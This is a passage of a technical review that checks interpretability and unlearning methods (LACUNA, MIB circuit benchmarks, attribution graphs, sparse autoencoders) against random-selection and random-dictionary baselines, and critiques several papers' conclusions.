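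For the sports facts, the fact-lookup selection is the same block of early layers for every athlete, so it is closer to a fixed rule than to a score for each fact. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. A stricter control would train other blocks of neighbouring layers to test whether the block chosen with the classifier works better than other early blocks.

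### Personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* combines the oracle design with a test of recovery. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented personal profiles, which included email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models did not memorize the data reliably. The forget set consists of three groups, so the target is a known 15 per cent of the eligible weights.

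This makes it possible to measure localization precision, meaning how well an unlearning method concentrates its changes on the target. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen target weight changed more than a randomly chosen non-target weight. Suppose two target weights change by 5 and 3, and three non-target weights change by 4, 2 and 1. The target weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the changes are unrelated to the target, the AUC is 0.5. The study considered the direction of a change and several other properties as well as its size, and credited each method with its best result.

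The table gives results for email addresses. AlphaEdit builds on ROME, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that can change all the weights. The oracle, OracleGrad, uses gradient difference and can change only the target weights. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Method | Precision, 1B model | Forgotten tokens still correct, 1B model | Change in MMLU, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.2 points |
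| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

The oracle's precision is high by construction. It is presumably below 1 because some of the permitted weights hardly changed. The design also partly explains the scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Both methods choose whole modules, but the target weights are scattered at random over all the eligible modules, so even the best choice of modules can't raise the AUC much above 0.5. Their precision within the chosen modules was no better, so neither method found the scattered weights. If ordinary training stores related facts closer together, a method that selects modules might do better on a real model.

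To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal data about other people. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the profiles, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. *LACUNA* takes this as evidence that precise unlearning erases information, while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

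The experiment cannot support that conclusion because the researchers never apply gradient difference to a random 15 per cent of the weights, or to all of them, anywhere in the study or its appendices. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in the number of weights it can change and in their location, and any of these differences could explain its better retention and lower leakage. For example, SimNPO's loss of 28.8 points on MMLU may result from changing every weight in the model, and a random mask of the same size as the oracle's might avoid most of that loss.

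The results for phone and licence numbers also count against the idea that precision is necessary. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on those fields, although its precision was never above 0.516. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, a result the researchers treat as an isolated exception.

### Knowing the location and choosing where to intervene

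*Storage Is Not Strategy* tests whether accurately locating a fact in a model helps a developer choose between two ways of removing it. The researchers inserted synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B either by training the model's own weights or by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes those weights and trains small extra matrices. A localization score identified which route had been used with an AUC of 0.981. The researchers then unlearned each fact by both routes, with the same objective and about the same number of weights. The route used to insert a fact was better for removing it in only 17 of 36 cases.

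Agreement on 17 of the 36 facts is close to chance, but it follows almost automatically from LoRA being the better intervention for 35 of them. If 18 facts entered by each route, as the study's 18 matched pairs suggest, the agreement could only be 17 or 19. It is 17 if the one exception was a fact stored in LoRA, and 19 if it was a fact stored in the model's own weights. The number 17 therefore adds nothing to the finding that LoRA was nearly always the better intervention.

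The experiment shows that LoRA worked better even for facts stored elsewhere. But it compares two tools, one of which may simply be better, and it doesn't show whether location helps in choosing among weights of the same kind. The correlation between the localization score and LoRA's margin was −0.23, not distinguishable from zero with 36 facts.

The paper's own method asks what a training step would do if it could change only one group of weights. For each group, it uses gradients to estimate the effect of the step on forgetting (F), on retained knowledge (R), on other protected behaviour (P) and on neutral text (N). Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

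(F − max(R, P, 0)) / |N|.

A group with F = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and N = 1 scores 1. Another with F = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and N = 1 scores 2 and ranks higher, although the step would remove less of the target information. A score that measured only localization might well rank the first group higher. The ranking also depends on the objective. The groups selected for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of 0.143. If the sets were the same size, they shared about a quarter of their members.

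### Why random selection wins on one dataset and loses on another

*Storage Is Not Strategy* compares ten selection methods, one of them random, on two datasets. The first, derived from TOFU, was used with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and the second, *LACUNA*, with its own 7B model. The utility score is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else. The table shows the utility of six attribution methods minus that of random selection, so a negative number means that random selection did better. The scales of the two datasets are not comparable. FILA, one of the methods, compares a weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set.

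| Method | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | *LACUNA*, NPO | *LACUNA*, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGLE | −0.13 | −0.29 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MemFlex | −0.09 | −0.20 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Activation | −0.04 | −0.15 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| Projected Causal | −0.11 | −0.12 | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| GRAIL | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.51 | +0.55 |
| FILA | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.26 | +0.57 |

On TOFU, random selection beat seven of the nine attribution methods under both objectives, much as Lee and colleagues had found with larger selections and other models. Even the paper's own score was only 0.002 to 0.003 ahead of random without a later refinement that revises the selection during training. On *LACUNA*, random selection came ninth of ten with NPO and last with SimNPO, and the methods that had lost to it on TOFU beat it clearly.

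Attribution methods probably didn't win on *LACUNA* by locating the stored data more accurately. The methods selected whole columns of MLP matrices. Each column contains thousands of weights, and the target weights are scattered at random, so every column has nearly the same share of them, except in the last two layers, which have none. A method therefore can't have won by choosing columns with many more target weights. It may have chosen columns where the stored changes were larger, or columns that are especially active on the questions in the forget set.

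A more likely reason is how much the data to forget differs from the data to keep. TOFU's forget and retain sets are both questions about invented authors. A value vector that matters to the first set probably matters to the second, so unfreezing the most important vectors exposes retained knowledge to damage. *LACUNA* always pairs two different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep, because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets involved the same kind. With different kinds, attribution can help by finding weights that deal with email addresses in general, even if it can't separate the weights for one person's address from those for another's.

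Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a procedure that separates biology from other subjects to varying degrees, then unlearned biology with three standard methods that used no information about how the models were trained. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much retained performance as the least separated one under two of the methods. Under the third, the loss was 1.3 times lower, but the error ranges overlapped. The training procedure also directed biology into a small set of weights, so it changed where biology was stored as well as how much it overlapped with other subjects. However, the unlearning methods did less damage in the better-separated models without being given that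 location.

The ranking of methods also depends on the unlearning objective. On *LACUNA*, Projected Causal ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while FILA moved from eighth to second. With gradient difference, the order of the leading methods varied with the kind of data and the random seed. A developer who validates a selection method against random weights with one objective would have to repeat the test after switching to another.

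None of this establishes whether unlearning at the true location protects against recovery. Lee and colleagues compared the oracle with an equal number of other weights but did not try to recover the information. *LACUNA* tried to recover it but did not make that comparison. The missing experiment is straightforward because *LACUNA*'s models and masks are public. It would apply gradient difference to the target weights and to several random masks of the same size, tune the learning rate separately for each, and run the same attack on all of them. Several masks are necessary because, with only 100 profiles, a single comparison would detect a drop from 20 leaked profiles to 10 under the oracle only about half the time.

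## Picking out the components that carry out a task

Attribution methods had a mixed record against random selection in editing and unlearning, where a developer changes the chosen parts of a model. They do much better at a simpler job, finding the parts that a model already uses for a task. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. A typical search for one has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "14 + 5 =" and "14 + 3 =".
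2. Score every component by its effect on the answer. The components may be attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or finer units such as single neurons or features.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but let only the k top-scoring components work normally. Give every other component the activation it had on the altered prompt.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer.

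The random control replaces the scores in step 2 with random numbers.

### Early tests against random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits written into a model by hand, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Three of the tests were strict. They required that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to do better on any given prompt, that the model's performance without the circuit be unrelated to its original performance, and that the circuit contain no redundant connections.

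The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, the one for repeating earlier text passed two, the one for completing code documentation passed one, and the ones for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years passed none.

The test for redundancy includes a random control. Shi and colleagues added a random path, assumed to contribute nothing, to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the path's connections. A connection in the original circuit is redundant if removing it changes the score no more than removing the random connection did. In two of the discovered circuits, a fifth of the connections could be removed with little effect.

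A more lenient test is whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than a chosen share of random circuits. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits, despite their faults, are far from random. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used this test with random circuits of the same size, drawn from all the model's components, and also ruled out chance as the explanation for its circuits' performance.

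However, random circuits are easy to beat. If a task needs five particular attention heads, a random tenth of the components contains all five in only about 1 in 100,000 draws (0.1⁵), and even a random half contains them in only about 1 in 32. A ranking that contains any information about the task should therefore beat random circuits by a wide margin, and one that doesn't beat them at all is probably badly flawed.

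### The faithfulness score

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, scores them by faithfulness. Let D(k) be the logit difference when only the top k components work normally. This is the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the altered prompt's answer. Then

faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0)),

averaged over the prompts. Suppose the difference is 6 for the full model and −4 when every component has its activation from the altered prompt. A circuit with a difference of 1 has a faithfulness of (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5. A circuit with a difference of 8 has a faithfulness of 1.2. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the answer.

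The benchmark's main score for ranking methods, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1 per cent of the components to all of them. If circuits of every size matched the full model, the CPR would be about 1.

A ranking whose faithfulness is 0 at every size up to half of the components still scores 0.25. The next size tested is all of the components, where faithfulness must be 1, and the triangle under the line between those two points has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A reader who took 0 as the level of chance would therefore see some merit in a useless ranking. A score below 0.25 means that faithfulness was negative at some size, so the circuit favoured the wrong answer even more than the model did with every component replaced.

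### Two gradient methods and a random ranking

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark with more tasks and included a random ranking. The table gives CPR for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, except in the last column, which uses a small Qwen model. The indirect-object task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

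| Ranking | Subject–verb agreement (4 tasks) | Arithmetic (4 tasks) | Science questions | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21–0.23 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 1.10–1.26 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.10–1.27 | 0.91–1.20 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.12–1.65 | 1.26–1.89 | 3.29 | 1.80 |

Integrated gradients beat random selection by a wide margin on all ten tasks. Input times gradient did as well on subject–verb agreement but scored 0.14 on every arithmetic task, slightly below random.

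That small deficit probably indicates performance no better than random, rather than worse than random. Arora and colleagues also report compactness, the share of cases in which a circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes with more weight on small circuits. On the arithmetic tasks, input times gradient scored 0.02, random selection scored 0.02 to 0.03, and integrated gradients scored 0.47 to 0.52.

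Matryoshka attribution learns to rank components through training. At each step it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of components that rank too low to be included, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

### Why one gradient method fails

Here the altered prompt is the reference input. Input times gradient uses the gradient at the original prompt only, while integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The two methods are identical with a single step, so varying the number of steps shows how much the averaging matters.

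On the benchmark's validation data, which covers 12 pairings of model and task, integrated gradients had an average CPR of 0.46 with one step, 0.82 with five and 1.30 with ten. Using thirty steps did not improve the average further. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, the method scored 0.25 with five steps, the level of a useless ranking, and 1.37 with ten. A developer who used five steps to save computing time could have concluded that integrated gradients does not work on this task.

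A likely reason is saturation, as in the earlier example where the output stops rising once x reaches 1. Attention heads use a function called softmax to divide their attention between tokens. When nearly all the attention goes to one token, small changes have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. One method that Arora and colleagues tested softens the softmax when computing gradients, and it averaged 1.31 on the same data with a single gradient calculation per example. But the method also changes how gradients pass through other operations, so its success does not establish that saturation is the cause.

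The errors are concentrated in the MLP blocks. The weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,057 components at this level and only 32 of them are MLP blocks, so a few misplaced blocks could ruin a circuit. When the researchers ranked individual MLP neurons instead, input times gradient scored 1.00 to 1.60 on the arithmetic tasks, matching integrated gradients, although its circuits were less compact. The paper does not explain why the method misranks MLP blocks in arithmetic but not in subject–verb agreement.

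Measuring effects directly does not guarantee a good ranking either. One patching method restored a single component's original activation while the model ran on the altered prompt, much as causal tracing does. Over the 12 pairings, its average CPR on the test data was only 0.01 above random, compared with 0.87 above random for replacing a single component in the original run. If the answer needs several components together, breaking any one of them loses the answer, so restoring only one does not bring it back.

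### Matched random sets for attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used graphs for Gemma-2-2B. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks down the MLP layers' computation. Even a short prompt typically produces 600 to 5,000 features. Their method tests each feature on four or five related prompts, records which words activate it most, and groups features under labels such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

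They tested the labels by using them to swap the model's answers. The model should complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To swap Texas for California, they suppressed the features labelled for Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified those labelled for Oakland, California and Sacramento. The swap succeeded if the model then output "Sacramento".

For each swap, they built three random sets, each with the same number of features from each layer as the labelled set. They drew these from the features eligible for intervention, leaving out any that belonged to a group labelled with a relevant concept. When a swap failed at the default strength, they searched for a better strength, whether the set was labelled or random.

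The labelled features still had an advantage, because the researchers tried seven combinations of labels for each swap (the city alone, the state and capital, and so on) and counted the best, while the random control had three attempts. The second column of the table removes this advantage by always using all three labels. The last column shows results for the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled set. All figures are the percentage of swaps that succeeded after the search for strength.

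| Subject | Best of seven labelled sets | All three labels | Best of three random sets | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8 | 43.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 41.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters | 18.9 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Labelled features beat random ones in every row, even in the stricter comparison. The evidence for painters is thin, with labelled features succeeding about ten times and random ones once in 90 swaps among only ten paintings. The published tables give inconsistent random success rates for state capitals before the search for strength (0.2 per cent in one place and 4.6 per cent in another), but labelled features do much better than either.

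The success came mainly from the labels. The graph's influence scores helped to select the pool of features, but ranking by influence alone did little better than random selection, and did worse for company founders. A closer test used Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points. Amplifying features chosen by their automatic labels, about 97 per attempt, succeeded for 40 states. Amplifying the 100 most influential features succeeded for six, although they had more than twice as much influence. A set of 22 features picked and labelled by hand succeeded for 38 states, and for none after the researchers shuffled its labels. The shuffled sets had less than a third of the influence of the originals, so they were not a fully matched control.

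An earlier version of the influence control was flawed because it had inherited the automatic labels and used them to choose subsets of the most influential features. Its success rates of 63 to 82 per cent suggested that influence alone was nearly enough. Without the labels, the same sets of features scored between 2 and 12 per cent.

The margin also depends on what counts as success. At the default strength, the model's old answer disappeared in 88 per cent of the book swaps with random features and 64 per cent with labelled ones. Random features also removed it more often for founders and painters. Labelled features did better only for state capitals, at 93 per cent against 83. If Birardi and Paulo had measured only whether the model stopped giving its old answer, their labels would have looked worse than random on three of the four subjects. Many safety uses, including unlearning, aim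 to make a model stop doing something, so this measure is closer to their purpose.

### From a circuit to an edit or an audit

Good attributions clearly beat random selection on the task for which they were computed. In that test, the experimenter keeps only the top components, and the rest cannot adapt to make up for a bad choice. Editing a model is different because the developer trains the chosen weights, which can then take on a new role. This is probably why training random weights worked about as well for unlearning as training the weights known to hold the information.

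The advantage can also depend on how the experimenter removes components. The scores above come from replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When Arora and colleagues set the activations to zero instead, gradient methods that had scored well did considerably worse. Deleting components from a model, as a developer might, is closer to setting their activations to zero.

The main obstacle to using this method in an audit is that it needs a known task. The auditor must already have prompts that produce the behaviour and altered prompts that do not. Rankings can carry over to related tasks, as the subtraction ranking did to addition and to sums with months, but this does not show that the method can reveal a behaviour nobody has thought to test.

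A high CPR can be misleading in an audit because CPR rewards circuits that perform the task better than the model does, as with Matryoshka attribution's score of 3.29 on science questions. When Arora and colleagues trained the method to match the full model's behaviour instead, its average CPR over ten tasks fell from 1.67 to just under 1, with no loss of compactness. *MIB*'s second score, the circuit–model distance, counts overshooting as an error because it measures the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests this score for explaining everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

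Arora and colleagues also used their method to find which weight changes from fine-tuning produce a behaviour. This use is much closer to editing, but their main comparison for it does not include a random selection of weights.

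## Sparse autoencoder features compared with random dictionaries

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose among items that the network already had, such as pixels, weights or attention heads. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they must train a dictionary of directions before they can score the directions or act on one of them. A control that swaps one feature for another from the same dictionary, as in Lee and colleagues' work on personal data, tests the choice of feature but not the dictionary. Testing the dictionary requires comparing it with either a dictionary of random directions or an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing.

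### The two halves of a feature and the four usual scores

In symbols, an SAE turns an activation vector x into feature strengths zⱼ and an approximation x̂:

zⱼ = f(eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here eⱼ and dⱼ are feature j's encoder and decoder directions, b and c are constants, and f sets most of the strengths to zero. Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active. Older designs limit the number of active features by penalizing the sum of the strengths. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each token, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. In every design, the encoder determines when a feature is active, and each active feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by its strength, to x̂.

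Researchers usually judge an SAE by four scores:

- Explained variance is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖². An SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.
- Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe a feature from the texts that activate it most. A model then predicts from the description which other texts activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5.
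- Sparse probing looks for a known concept, such as positive sentiment. It picks the feature whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing, measured with a benchmark called RAVEL, replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else.

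An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first half of the RAVEL score and nearly 1 on the second, so the level to beat is about 0.5, not 0.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a randomized-model test on SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on the activations of five versions of each:

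1. The ordinary trained model.
2. A model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the original.
3. The same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) left in place.
4. The model as it was before any training.
5. The trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

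The fifth version is the negative control, so descriptions of its features should be no better than guesses. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, allowed 32 to be active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

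In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomized versions' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The interpretability gap was wider in small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one.

Guided Backprop failed this test on photographs because its heatmaps hardly changed. Here the SAEs found different features in each network, and only the average scores were alike. This result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the SAEs, as Heap and colleagues also conclude. The score also hardly distinguished a tiny SAE from the standard one on the 1-billion-parameter model, although the tiny SAE, with only four features active at once, reconstructed the activations clearly worse.

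Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network yields interpretable features. The first is that text is already sparse, because any given word or topic appears only occasionally. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros. A layer of random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which is a sum of the same few causes in new directions. An SAE can find those causes although the network learned nothing. The second explanation is that random networks create sparsity themselves. In a toy experiment, the outputs of an untrained network were fairly sparse even when its inputs were pure Gaussian noise. The experiments do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

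Features from random networks tended to be active on one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some had accurate descriptions despite being active on many different words. One feature in the largest model responded to phrases about economic development.

Researchers who replied in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring. "Active on this word" is the easiest description to write and to check, so a dictionary full of single-word features gets a high average score. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-word features, but could make little sense of the others. A fairer comparison would score only features that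 are active on a similar variety of tokens in the trained and random networks.

### Recovering known features

An SAE can also fail on a network that has learned something. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from known features, because the true features of a language model are unknown. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and 20 active at once.

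When all the true features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs (the last learns a nested series of dictionaries) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features, while TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction that BatchTopK learned.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most frequent ones. If real SAEs behave similarly, they are especially likely to miss features for rare behaviours, such as a reaction to a hidden trigger.

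The wrong directions can still reconstruct much of the data. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes 0.35², or 12 per cent, of the vector's squared length. If the remainder behaves like a new random vector, 20 such steps leave 0.88²⁰, or 8 per cent. A random dictionary could therefore explain roughly 92 per cent of the variance if the features were chosen ideally, one at a time. An SAE has to choose all 20 in one pass and does worse, but a result of 71 per cent does not prove that it has found the right directions.

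### Three random dictionaries on real models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at random values. These come closer to a random control than the test by Heap and colleagues, because the language model stays intact. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder learns normally.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions that never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
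- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may change them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns normally.

The researchers trained all of them on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table gives BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

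| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched full training on editing and nearly matched it on explained variance. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, in a single run with 200 features each. The fully frozen baselines did worse than full training on most measures. With the JumpReLU design, the frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder 0.60, against 0.85 for full training. In a separate set of BatchTopK runs, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing when 160 or more features were active, against 0.72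 to 0.74 for full training.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched them on both tasks. The probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

The significance results also depend on which baselines are included. Across all models and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Without the soft-frozen decoder, the counts were 19 of 24 on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder accounts for six of the ten editing comparisons without a significant difference. The other four are weak evidence of equality because each condition had only three runs.

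The editing results are informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, where full training scored 0.72, the frozen encoder 0.64 and the frozen decoder 0.55. In Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including a frozen JumpReLU decoder that had failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. Scores at layer 19 of Gemma were also close to 0.5. A baseline that matches full training in Llama or at layer 19 of Gemma is therefore matching an SAE that hardly edits anything.

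Interpretability and probing scores both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so good scores with a frozen decoder do not show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the appropriate control for these two scores. It did worst on one-feature probing, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score of 0.638 was still well above guessing, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 random features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

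### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The evidence that a nearly random dictionary performs as well as a trained one comes mainly from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this decoder cannot have learned the model's features, because they calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true direction. This rules out a close match, but a direction can be useful without closely matching a true one.

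Let u be a feature's starting direction and w a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. A soft-frozen decoder direction that has moved as far as it may is

d = 0.8u + 0.6w,

which also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose w freely. If w points along a real feature of the model, d has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. The activations in Gemma have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304 = 1/48, or 0.02. The learned part can therefore be some 29 times as large as chance alignment. "Near its random start" is a fair description of d, but "random" is not.

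Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table also gives the length of the learned part that each limit allows. It ends with the completely frozen decoder, which uses the same kind of random starting directions.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned part | Compared with chance | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 29 times | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
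| 0.90 | 0.44 | 21 times | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 15 times | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | – | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The paper argues from the first three rows that probing and editing scores are insensitive to how much the decoder learns. The last row suggests that this is wrong for editing. A cosine of 0.95 permits only a small change of direction, but preventing even that change lowers the explained variance by 0.26 and removes most of the remaining advantage in editing. The probing score is no worse for the frozen decoder than for the soft-frozen ones, so the criticism of that score still holds.

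The limit of 0.8 was based on one ordinary JumpReLU training run. After a twentieth of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, against 86 per cent at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of "lazy" training, in which small adjustments to random directions produce most of the improvement. But small adjustments to thousands of directions can contain a lot of information about the model, and the experiment does not show that they contain none.

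Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend comparing new designs with all three baselines on each score separately, instead of giving a single pass or fail. A trained dictionary can clearly outperform a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to AlphaEarth embeddings, which summarize places on the Earth's surface in 64 numbers. The best SAE explained 97.3 per cent of the variance, and a frozen decoder explained 77.5 per cent. Baseline scores can also be high, as the frozen decoder explained more variance than the first 16 principal components, a standard statistical summary, which explained 69.6 per cent.

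### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

If a feature is a property of the language model, an SAE trained from a different random start should also find it. This is a stricter test than any of the four scores, and several 2026 studies have used it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, whereas two random dictionaries would practically never produce such a match. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

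The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9 per cent, against 11.3 per cent for stable features). As a group, however, the unstable features of one SAE occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another, which suggests that each SAE had divided the same region differently. If so, an examiner could rely on the region without relying on any single feature in it.

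Other estimates are lower. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds. Estimates differ partly because of how much the SAEs were trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality approached the reference's early, and probing scores hardly depended on the amount of data, but the share of features that closely matched one in the reference, in both encoder and decoder directions, kept rising. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, it was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. For an older design, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

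These figures may even overstate how well the features match. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. A shared start would make their features more likely to match, especially if training moves the directions as little as Korznikov and colleagues observed.

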